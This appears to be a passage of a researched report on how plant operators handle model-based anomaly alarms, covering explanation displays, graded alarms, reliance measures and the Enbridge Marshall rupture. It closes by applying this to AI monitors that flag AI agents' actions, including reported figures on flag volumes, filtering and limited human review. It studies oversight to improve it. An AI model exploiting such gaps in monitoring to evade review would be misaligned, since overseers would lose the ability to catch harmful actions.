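For example, a pump bearing might read 71 °C when the model predicts 58 °C, a residual of 6.5 times the typical error. If vibration and flow are each off by 1.5 times their own typical errors, a chart of each sensor's contribution would attribute 68% of the total to the bearing temperature. The engineer would then know where to look, but the chart would be identical if the bearing were healthy and its thermometer had drifted.

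A plot of the actual reading against the expected one shows why the model raised an alert, but not whether the alert is right, because the expected reading comes from the same model. If a hard frost makes the model predict badly, the gap between the two lines will look as wide as it would for a real fault. To check the alert, staff need evidence from outside the model, such as a second thermometer, an inspection or a log showing that somebody had just started a test.

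Similar past cases can help operators judge an alert. If engineers found a fault behind six of the last ten alerts with the same pattern, the next one deserves much more attention than an average alert with a 2% chance of being right. With only ten cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Time to failure is harder to estimate. Suppose the bearing is 8 °C hotter than it should be and warms by another half a degree a month. In 20 months it will reach its 90 °C alarm limit on a hot afternoon at full load. If the true rate could be anything from a quarter of a degree to one degree a month, that could take between 10 and 40 months. The alarm limit is also not the temperature at which the bearing fails.

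A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. Walker and colleagues predicted the temperature of pump motors at nuclear plants and gave each prediction a 95% interval, which should contain the real value 95 times in 100. They then tested unusual readings with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its interval contained the real value 43% of the time for the readings closest to the training data and 4% for the farthest. Another model gave quite narrow intervals for the farthest readings, and none contained the real value. A display that shows confidence should therefore also show the result of a novelty check.

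### The Boxberg study

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed several of these displays to staff from the Boxberg power station in Germany. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. The study covered one 900 MW coal-fired unit, which four or five operators run from a control room in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. The unit's owner, LEAG, supplied more than three terabytes of sensor readings and alarm records from ten years. The detector was an autoencoder trained on data from normal operation.

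On the dashboard, an operator picks a part of the plant, such as the equipment that grinds the coal, and sees its anomaly scores over time. Selecting an anomaly brings up four kinds of explanation:

- Similar situations light up on the same chart. The software treats the size of the error on each signal as a fingerprint and groups anomalies whose fingerprints are alike. If a field operator traced one of them to a clogged mill two weeks ago, the new one may have the same cause.
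- A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributed to the anomaly.
- A trend chart plots a chosen sensor's actual readings against the values the autoencoder reconstructed, which stand in for normal ones.
- A list gives the conventional alarms that came on at the same time.

Operators could also confirm an anomaly, object to it or add a note.

In September 2023 the researchers showed the dashboard to a group of operators at LEAG's training centre, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant for 40 years. They rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

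All five operators gave the ring chart the highest rating because it would show them where to send a field operator. Most did the same for the trend chart. Today, they have to look up a sensor's limits in another part of the control system and compare them with the trend by hand. The researchers had doubted that the alarm list would add anything, since every alarm is already on the operators' screens, but the operators valued it because it saved them from searching for the relevant ones.

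The operators' main worry was the feedback buttons. A "chronic dissenter" who always clicked "object" could teach the software to hide real anomalies. Palo Verde's software, which becomes less sensitive to patterns that engineers dismiss, has a similar weakness. The operators also agreed that the AI may alert them but must never act by itself. They wanted to judge first whether an anomaly was real, and one field operator noted that someone beside an engine can hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room can.

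These ratings help in choosing what to build, especially as the operators could explain which slow manual step each chart would replace. They are weak evidence that the charts improve decisions, because the dashboard ran on old data and nobody measured whether operators accepted true alarms and rejected false ones while running the plant. A chart that made every anomaly look real might have got the same ratings. Operators' opinions of a display can also be mistaken, as some were in the Sasol trial.

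### The studies with PSEG Nuclear

Idaho National Laboratory has spent several years developing a similar tool, VIPER, with PSEG Nuclear, the owner of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. VIPER checks the pumps that supply a plant's cooling water. Its main diagnosis is waterbox fouling, in which debris builds up where the water enters the condenser. The screen shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence in it, current readings, a 24-hour forecast, the readings that most influenced the diagnosis, and how a reading's current value compares with past ones.

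In tests of the first version in 2022, staff treated the diagnosis as one more piece of evidence and were more willing to trust it once they could verify it. They also wanted the model to reach its diagnosis the way they would, so the developers added the comparison with past values. A model that works this way would be easier for staff to check, but it might miss the same faults they do. Detectors are valuable partly because they find faults people would not have looked for, such as the motor at Duke that ran a few degrees too warm.

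At a nuclear conference in 2023, Walker and colleagues showed a reduced version to visitors and collected 32 survey responses:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app gives enough information to trust its recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The chart of influential readings makes me comfortable with it | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I would decide without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
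| I would trust the model over my own conclusion | 7 | 16 | 9 |

The researchers concluded that the app's explanations foster trust, but the last row supports a more cautious reading. Only 7 of the 32 respondents said they would side with the model when it contradicted their own belief, and early alerts often contradict what an operator believes. Most respondents were probably not the analysts the tool is meant for, and none of them had to make a decision.

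The next survey, reported in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024), reached plant staff at an innovation fair at the utility. Visitors watched a demonstration of two to five minutes and then answered up to four questions. Between 14 and 24 people answered each question. Asked what was unnecessary, 17 of 22 said nothing was. Several wanted more, including normal ranges beside the trends and an estimate of the time to failure. A few suggested an overview screen with the detail underneath, which is probably the better way to satisfy people who want everything. Three remarks alluded to AI replacing staff.

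Seven people with some experience of maintenance then tried VIPER remotely, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. For the first ten minutes, before anyone had explained the screen, they thought aloud while a researcher moved the mouse for them. Most relied on the table of influential readings to verify the diagnosis, as the designers had intended, but the check boxes next to it confused most of them. Four of the seven called the shaded band around the forecast redundant or unnecessary. The forecast didn't give the time to failure that visitors to the fair had asked for, because a prediction of tomorrow's temperature doesn't show how many weeks a pump has left.

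Six of the seven people correctly identified the model's current diagnosis when the researchers asked. The diagnosis is the most important item on the screen, so even one wrong answer in such a small test is a useful warning. Two people had said that the overall diagnosis did not stand out from those of the individual models.

VIPER also has a help page where language models explain the charts in words. In one test, a model correctly named motor current as the largest influence on a "healthy" diagnosis but misread the label DT as "digital thermometer". DT stands for differential temperature, which was the strongest sign of fouling in an earlier example. Newcomers need these explanations most, and they might miss a mistake that an experienced analyst would notice.

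None of this work tested whether VIPER improves decisions, though Walker and colleagues have proposed experiments that would. In one, staff would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without, and researchers would record their accuracy, speed and confidence. Another would track trust over time by having staff enter their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Their trust should grow as the two diagnoses keep matching.

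Asking analysts to enter a diagnosis before they see the model's is a good idea, because it makes them look at the evidence before the model can influence them. But counting how often the two diagnoses match is a poor way to earn trust when faults are rare. If a pump is healthy in 98 cases out of 100, software that always answered "healthy" would match a competent analyst about 98 times. People would need to see how the model's diagnoses compared with the analysts' in the cases where a fault was later confirmed.

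The laboratory does not seem to have published results from the trust-over-time experiment. Its researchers presented a human factors evaluation of the interface at a conference in June 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society (2025). That month, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trustworthiness and Trust* that they were running experiments on whether colour-coding a language model's confidence changes how people use its answers.

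### Graded alarms

Most alarms are either on or off. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has several levels that show the operator how likely a fault is.

The company with 10,000 models can show what this adds. It could use its low and high thresholds at once and label each alert by the highest one its score exceeds:

| Level | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are right |
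|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 1.2 | 2 | 38% |
| Possible | 0.6 | 98 | 0.6% |
| Both together | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |

Staff now know which three alerts to open first, even though the detector is no better than before. Plants can also use the levels to decide who receives an alert. On the earlier figures for the feed pump, a busy operator should check an alert only if the chance of a fault is above 4%, and an engineer should check one if the chance is above 0.08%. So "likely" alerts are worth an operator's time even during a disturbance, and "possible" ones should go to an engineer or a monitoring centre.

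In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an automatic monitor that used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. People did a tracking task while also judging from four numbers whether a signal was present. These graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and they used the likelihood in their decisions without necessarily adding to their mental load.

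Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with on-off alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). People with the graded alarm trusted it more, complied with it more often and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. When participants could check alarms against the raw data, both groups made better decisions about them, but only the on-off group did worse on the second task, presumably because the graded group knew which alarms were worth checking.

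Extra alert levels don't always help. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, an alert with three levels was no better than one with two. About three quarters of the alerts in those experiments were right, so there was less to gain from sorting them than when only 2% are right.

The lower level also creates a risk that staff will learn to ignore alerts marked "possible", which account for a third of the faults the company detects. If nobody opens those alerts, the effect is the same as raising the threshold.

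To label alerts honestly, a plant has to know how often alerts at each level turn out to be right. An anomaly score of 6.5 doesn't show this, because it is not a probability. The company gets about 96 "likely" alerts a month. If staff find the cause of each one, they can use a month's alerts to estimate the share that are right to within about ten percentage points. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. If a cold spell pushed 50 healthy machines over the high threshold, only about 2% of that day's "likely" alerts would be right.

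Likelihood is also different from priority. Operators already read red as high priority, so if red also meant "likely", they could confuse the two.

### The simulated formaldehyde plant

One large experiment did record what people did with different displays, though it tested conventional alarms and not alerts from a learned detector. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each of four groups had one more aid than the last:

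| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Everyone faced three faults. In the first two, the pressure in a methanol tank was falling and there were few alarms. In the third, the reactor was in danger of overheating during an alarm flood.

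Participants valued the colours. In the flood, group 2 rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at an average of 4.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.2 in group 1. The AI suggestions did not produce a similar rise, as group 4 rated its procedures about the same as group 3 did.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same experiment, significantly fewer people in group 2 than in group 1 let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm during the flood. The two groups had similar numbers of alarms, so the colours probably helped by showing people which ones to deal with. The colours made no significant difference to errors in the two quieter scenarios. The result for errors in the flood is not strong by itself (p = 0.034), because the study compared the two groups in 31 tests and one or two of those would probably look significant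 by chance. Group 2 also kept the reactor under control for longer, which makes a real benefit more likely.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe individual sessions in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. When alarms had no colours, some people followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical. Even with colours, nobody managed to concentrate only on the reactor alarm during the alarm flood, although a supervisor had told them to. One person hit the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

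Many people in group 4 preferred the procedures to the AI's suggestions, and some used the AI only when they had no time to read a procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. When a suggestion seemed to conflict with the procedure, people stopped using the AI. A short instruction to adjust a valve gives an operator nothing to check, and the operator also has to reconcile it with the procedure.

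*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI support can improve performance and reduce workload, but that people may understand the situation less well as they become too dependent on its guidance. So some users can ignore an aid while others rely on it too much, and an average across users would not show either group.

### Do explanations help people reject false alarms?

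The case for explanations is that they let staff see when an alert is wrong. VIPER and the Boxberg dashboard were both built to let operators judge whether an anomaly was real. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues give this some support, since people who could check a product's true state made good decisions even when nine alarms in ten were false.

Critics reply that an explanation mostly makes advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong, and did not make the person and the AI together more accurate.

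The two positions are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). When a maze was hard enough that checking the AI's route took effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation reduced that effort. Explanations made little difference in mazes that were already easy to check.

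On this account, a plant should favour displays that help people check an alert quickly over those that only explain why the model raised it. VIPER links its trends to the operations log, so an analyst can identify a false alert in seconds, for example by seeing that a reading jumped because somebody switched a pump off. A chart of contributions can also save time by showing where to look, but on its own it shows only what the model responded to.

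Neither ratings nor a count of how often people follow the advice can show whether a particular display improves decisions. Several recent experiments have therefore recorded the decisions themselves, many of them on alerts about computer intrusions. These resemble plant alerts in that analysts must sort real ones from false ones. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counts how often people change their first judgement after reading an explanation. This count shows whether the explanation has any influence, but not whether the changes are for the better.

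*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns alerts about attacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after seeing the interface. It uses one measure for switching to the AI's answer when the AI is right and another for keeping a correct first judgement when the AI is wrong. An explanation that helps people tell when the AI is right should raise the first without lowering the second. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on advice to tutors, similarly separates following wrong suggestions from ignoring right ones. A test should also include alerts that the AI got wrong, because any persuasive display would look good if every alert were correct. *ContextBuddy* (2025) gave people four alerts with each version of its display. The AI had classified two correctly with high confidence and two incorrectly with low confidence, one a false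 alarm and the other a miss.

However, an explanation that persuades operators to act could be worth showing with alerts that a monitoring centre has already filtered, even if it would be harmful with the detector's raw alerts. Suppose it makes operators stop the feed pump for 20 more alerts in every hundred, without checking and regardless of whether the alerts are true. At the earlier costs of £250,000 for a missed fault and £20,000 for stopping a healthy pump, this saves money if more than about 7% of alerts are right. If 70% of the filtered alerts call for action, the explanation would save an average of £35,000 per alert by preventing missed faults and lose £1,200 through unnecessary stops. With raw alerts, of which 2% are right, it would save £1,000 and lose about £3,900.

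## Checking whether operators depend on alarms too much or too little

A display that persuades staff to act is useful if they ignore too many true alerts, and harmful if they already act on too many false ones. To find out which is happening, a plant has to compare what staff did with what was wrong with the machines. Asking staff how much they trust the software isn't enough, because in the experiments by Wiczorek and Meyer and by Holland and colleagues, people changed how they used an aid while their trust ratings stayed the same. The right rating also depends on the detector. Four out of five might be far too high for a detector with 2% precision and too low for one with 95%.

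### Four measures

A plant can measure dependence directly with four figures:

- the share of true alarms that staff act on
- the share of false alarms that staff act on
- the share of faults without an alarm that staff find before the machine fails
- the time from an alarm to the response

The first two measure compliance, and the third measures reliance. A low share of faults found by staff when no alarm sounds suggests heavy reliance. If ten faults in a year raise no alarm and staff find three of them on rounds or in the trends, the share is 30%.

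"Acting" should mean taking the step that a real fault would require, such as stopping the pump or ordering a repair. An operator who checks a false alert and closes it has done the right thing, so the plant should record checks separately. Response times should include the alarms that nobody answered. Otherwise, if staff answer six alarms in ten within five minutes and never answer the other four, the average response time will still be five minutes or less.

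The plant also has to know which alarms were true, but it can't know this for alerts that an analyst closed without an inspection. Inspecting a random sample of closed alerts helps, but not enough when faults are rare. If inspectors check 300 closed alerts and find no faults, up to 1% of closed alerts could still be true. For the company with 10,000 models and about 100 alerts a day, that could mean one dismissed fault a day.

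### Separating skill from readiness to act

An operator who acts on nearly every true alarm may be good at recognising faults, or may act on every alarm, true or false. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each alarm seems more or less serious to the operator, that true alarms tend to seem more serious than false ones, and that the operator acts when an alarm seems serious enough to pass a personal cut-off.

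Let H be the share of true alarms acted on and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is the measure of skill that Wiczorek and Meyer used, and c measures reluctance to act. A negative c means the operator acts readily. The table shows four invented operators who each received 50 true and 50 false alarms.

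| Operator | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 25 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 0 | −1.28 |

A and B are equally good at telling true alarms from false ones, but A acts on alarms much more readily. D acts on as many true alarms as A but cannot tell true alarms from false ones at all. If B is too cautious, training B to recognise faults would not address the main problem. D needs better information or an easier way to check alarms.

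Whether A or B has the better cut-off depends on precision and costs. Suppose acting on an alert means stopping the feed pump and, as before, a missed fault costs £250,000 and stopping a healthy pump costs £20,000. With raw alerts, of which 2% are right, A's decisions cost an average of £10,300 per alert and B's about £4,500. With alerts filtered by a monitoring centre, of which 70% are right, A's cost £20,500 and B's £88,100. So A depends too much on the raw alerts, and B depends too little on the filtered ones.

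These counts clearly show that B is more cautious, but not that C is more skilled than A. With 50 alarms of each kind, the margin of error on each d′ is about 0.6, and the values for A and C differ by only 0.4. A plant will therefore usually learn whether its staff are too ready or too reluctant to rely on alarms well before it can rank them by skill.

People also adjust their cut-off to how often alarms are true. Staff who act readily in a test where half the alarms are real may be much more reluctant when only 2% are, so c from such a test doesn't carry over to the plant, though d′ should carry over better. In *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory proposed using the same theory to compare people's trust in language models at nuclear plants with the models' trustworthiness, but they have only set out the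 framework so far.

### Test alarms and simulator trials

A plant with four true alerts a year would need more than seven years to collect 30, but it can get cases sooner by creating them. For analysts, engineers can add recorded faults to the normal queue, along with false alerts whose cause the engineers know. The software should tell the analyst that an alert was a test as soon as the analyst decides, before anyone stops a machine. This also gives the analyst feedback that real alerts rarely provide.

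Too many tests would change the behaviour they are meant to measure. At the company with 102 alerts a day, adding one test fault a day would raise the share of alerts caused by a fault from 1.8% to 2.7%. Adding ten would raise it to more than 10%, which would give analysts good reason to check alerts more carefully than they normally do.

Feeding false readings to an operator running a live plant is dangerous, so these tests should be run in a simulator. Testers can also simulate a fault with the alarm switched off, which is the most practical way to measure the third figure. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they probably do better there than on a quiet night shift.

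The number of trials limits what a plant can conclude. If operators failed to respond 10% of the time, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Thirty trials without a failure therefore let the plant conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%, but not that it is much lower. With one failure in 30 trials, the upper limit rises to about 15%, and the plant needs 46 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 10%. The trials should also cover many people and several faults, because one operator's 30 successes show little about the others.

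Safety studies often assume such a rate without any trials. A layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) says these studies often use 0.1 as the chance that the operator's response fails, without any real justification. If the process goes wrong once in 10 years and the operator is the only safeguard, the study will predict one accident in 100 years. If operators actually fail half the time, there will be one in 20 years.

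For a machine learning alarm, the 0.1 probability of failure has to cover the detector as well as the operator's response. A model that catches 90% of faults already reaches 0.1, even if operators act on every alarm. If they also fail to act on one true alarm in ten, the safeguard fails for 19% of faults.

Thirty trials need not be expensive. Atkinson collected data during simulator refresher training that a British process plant was already running. A plant could add one critical alarm to each operator's session and record whether the operator responds correctly and in time.

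### Response logs and questionnaires

Control systems already record when an alarm came on, when an operator acknowledged it and which controls the operator moved. From these logs, a plant can calculate response times and find alarms that no action followed. The logs don't record whether the alarm was true, whether anyone looked at the trend first, or whether the operator had started to fix the problem before the alarm. Amazu and colleagues note that plants store operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. At one gas company, the way the data had been recorded made it hard to work out how operators behaved.

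The alarm usefulness questionnaire asks operators to put each alarm, as it arrives, into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. It first appeared in a 1997 report for the HSE, which turned the answers into a score using weights it called "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA 191 adopted the questionnaire and suggested a target score below 2.0. According to Atkinson, the original warnings about the weights and the target had disappeared by the third edition, and nobody had tested whether two operators would rate the same alarm alike.

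Atkinson tested whether qualified operators with at least three years' experience agreed in their ratings of alarms. In one simulated scenario, 13 operators rated 28 alarms, and in another, six rated 23. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.175 in the first scenario and 0.196 in the second. All 13 operators in the first scenario rated one alarm; two said it needed action and five said it was of little use.

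The wording of the categories may partly explain the disagreement, since an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it. The operators also had no training in using the categories. Atkinson also suggests that the alarms may have been ambiguous, in which case the disagreement is a useful sign of how differently people would respond. Even a reliable version would measure operators' opinions of alarms, and an operator can call an alarm a nuisance and still answer it every time.

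### Predicting correct responses from logs

Amazu and colleagues tested whether log data from the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier could predict who would handle a fault correctly. They analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants, each of whom faced three faults. Their models used the number of alarms, how many alarms the participant acknowledged, how many process displays they opened, how quickly they responded, which fault they faced and which set of aids they had.

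The best model was right 89.5% of the time and caught 78% of the failures. People succeeded in about 72% of runs, so always predicting success would be right that often. The third fault was also much harder than the others. By the study's estimates, almost everyone handled the first, about 83% handled the second and only about 35% handled the third. Predicting success for the first two and failure for the third would be right about 82% of the time, without any data on what the person did. The behavioural data therefore seem to add only around seven percentage points to the accuracy.

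Even that gain is partly circular, because the strongest predictor was the number of alarms, and operators who make mistakes cause more alarms. In the third scenario, the researchers classed a run as a failure if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm, which was also included in the number of alarms. That number covered the whole run, so the model wasn't predicting the failure in advance. Stepping in before an operator fails would require a model that uses only the first few minutes of a run.

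The time people took to make their first move had no predictive value, so a plant shouldn't treat a fast first reaction as a sign of a good response. When the researchers added questionnaires, people's ratings of how well they understood the situation became one of the strongest predictors, and the alarm count was no longer a predictor. A plant may therefore learn more by asking people about a specific event than by asking whether they trust the system, although ratings given after a run may be influenced by how it went.

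The study measured whether people controlled a real fault. It included no false alarms for them to reject, so it can't show whether too much dependence on alarms shows up in logs.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge broke at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge did not realise this for more than 17 hours, and in that time its control centre in Edmonton restarted the line twice. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it pumped into the line during the restarts. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs the control centre's decisions.

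Enbridge's leak detection software calculated the flow and pressure to expect in each section of pipe and compared them with the meter readings. It worked much like a normal behaviour model, except that engineers built it from the physics of the pipeline instead of training it on data. Operators couldn't check an alarm against a single reading, so they asked a specialist analyst whether each alarm was real.

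The usual harmless explanation was column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is low. It often occurs on high ground and when a line starts or stops. Three shifts used this explanation or inherited it:

| Time | Evidence of a leak | How staff explained it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | Sudden loss of pressure at Marshall, then a severe leak alarm | Column separation during a planned shutdown | Left the line shut for ten hours, as scheduled |
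| Monday, 4:04 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms, hardly any pressure, little oil arriving | Column separation, with oil drained to low points | Pumped for an hour |
| Monday, 7:20 a.m. | The same again | Column separation, so the alarms were "false" | Pumped for another half hour |
| Monday, 10:16 a.m. | An operator had found Sunday's pressure drop in the records | A computer or instrument fault, since nobody had phoned | A manager agreed to a third start |

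An employee of a gas company rang at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek, before the third start.

Staff found it easy to accept column separation as the explanation for a leak alarm because it was so often right. In 2010, leak alarms led to between 1.6 and 4.2 calls to the analysts per 12-hour shift, and one analyst said that about three in five calls were due to column separation. If that was typical, staff used the explanation roughly 700 to 1,800 times a year. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz said that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false.

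Those figures cover leak alarms in general, but on this pipeline, staff had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat. According to the NTSB, the operators did not first check the elevation profile or the alarm history to rule out a leak. They judged the alarm by what was common across the control centre, although they had much less reason to dismiss it based on the line's own record.

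The explanation was also hard to disprove, because a rupture empties the pipe and so produces the same signs as column separation. Staff could still test one prediction, that pumping would refill the pipe and restore the pressure. A shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. After almost an hour, the pressure at Marshall had not risen above 3 pounds per square inch. Oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and only 71,000 gallons had arrived. Under Enbridge's procedures, staff should have treated a shortfall above 10% as a confirmed leak, but they concluded that they needed to pump again.

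Staff had some reasons to doubt the alarms. The night-shift analyst found that nobody had adjusted the software for closed valves at another station, which could have produced extra signs of column separation. Sunday's leak alarm had cleared by itself, as such alarms do when the flow stops. The night operator said nobody had told him about it at the shift change.

The control centre complied too little with the leak alarm and depended too much on the analyst's account of it. It is unclear from the evidence whether the cause was poor skill or reluctance to act. Operators had little chance to build skill because their training simulators had no alarms from the leak detection software. But the night operator had noticed signs of a leak. During the first restart he told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking", and after the second he said that it looked like a leak.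 He had the authority to stop the line and did so both times, but nobody treated the leak as real.

### Records that would have shown the habit

Enbridge could have found this habit before a rupture, most simply by checking how long pumps kept running during unresolved leak alarms. Company rules required staff to shut down a line if they couldn't explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes. Enbridge adopted this limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when the same control centre had also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. A monthly comparison of alarm times with pump records would have shown how often they did so. This count doesn't require knowing which alarms were true, so it works even where real faults are extremely rare.

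A second useful record would have been a list of leak alarms with the analyst's explanation and any evidence from outside the software, such as an inspection. If analysts had attributed hundreds of alarms to "column separation" and few entries included such evidence, a manager could have seen that staff were accepting the explanation without testing it. Sorting the list by pipeline would have shown how unusual that explanation was on this one.

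Staff had also used a draft procedure earlier in the year that allowed them to pump for longer than ten minutes. Every use of an unapproved procedure should have prompted a review. Enbridge didn't require a written record of what one shift told the next. Simulator results couldn't show how operators handled leak alarms that the simulator didn't produce.

After the accident, Enbridge introduced written handover procedures, added flow meters to the line and told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. That last change stops an analyst from offering a comforting explanation, but it also gives the operator less to check. The company later had to report on its leak alarms to the US authorities. Its January 2018 report (Enbridge, 2018) includes a leak alarm report and a table of times when it had suspended the leak detection software.

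### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, interpret that output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article doesn't mention the opposite error of ignoring correct warnings, which was the problem at Marshall. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

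These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A power station's detector could fall under the 2027 date if the plant relies on it for safety, but one that only helps to schedule maintenance may not count as high-risk.

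In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a lead author, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include models of the process that drift over time and people or systems bypassing safety processes. According to a catalogue summary, it also calls for clear procedures for keeping a human in the loop and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. The guidance is not legally binding.

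Neither document sets a minimum share of true alarms that staff must act on, so each plant has to decide what evidence to keep. An organisation chart, a training certificate and a stop button are not enough. Enbridge's operators had final authority to stop the flow, passed regular tests and had a ten-minute rule, and might well have satisfied an inspector who checked only paperwork.

Records of what staff do would be better evidence. A plant could test whether staff interpret alerts correctly by giving them a mix of true and false alerts, and keep the results with the number of cases and the margin of error. Simulator trials with the alarm switched off would show whether they notice problems the detector misses. The plant could also log each dismissed alert with the reason given, and inspect a random sample. It should count how often staff exceeded a time limit or bypassed a procedure, and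 record what managers did about it. It would need to repeat the tests after retraining the model or changing the display, because the old results describe how people responded to a different system.

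## What plant alarms predict about human oversight of AI monitors

Companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code, have much the same problem as a plant with 10,000 models. Nobody can read everything the agents do, so a second AI model, the monitor, watches their actions and flags some for a person to judge. A monitor can also watch an industrial process or a computer network in this way. Plants have used alarms far longer than anyone has used AI monitors, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect when people review these flags.

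### Four predictions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and one of them is harmful. The monitor catches the harmful action but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This produces about 1,000 false flags a day, so only about 0.1% of all flags are correct. At three minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 50 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, 1,000 times lower.

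Together with the evidence from plants, this leads to four predictions:

| Prediction | Plant evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| When harm is rare, most flags are false | The base rate calculation; Duke Energy, where about 0.7% of alarms led to action |
| Reviewers sort flags by habit unless checking is cheap | The simulated chemical plant; Enbridge, where staff blamed leak alarms on column separation |
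| False flags cluster after a change in the AI or its work | Duke's unexpected alarms during the polar vortex |
| As flags become more accurate, people stop ignoring them and start accepting them unchecked | The simulated plant, where most people obeyed alarms that were 90% right; Schuler's meta-analysis |

The prediction about rare harm is the safest because it follows from arithmetic. The predictions about habit and unchecked acceptance depend heavily on short experiments with students. The prediction about clusters follows from how models learn, but its only field evidence is a single account without numbers.

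### When harm is rare

The best published figures on AI monitors come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected them for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, or one to two per thousand. Other software then filters and summarises the flags, and people review about 50 cases a week, or about one for every 2,000 flags.

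Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what share of flags are correct. If the filter never discards a real problem, that share is at most 0.05%, half the precision in the invented example. But if one in 10,000 of the discarded flags is a real problem, the filter discards about ten real problems a week, while people see 50 cases. The filter does the same job as Duke's analysts, but it passes on about 0.05% of flags, whereas they opened a case for about 1% of alarms. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

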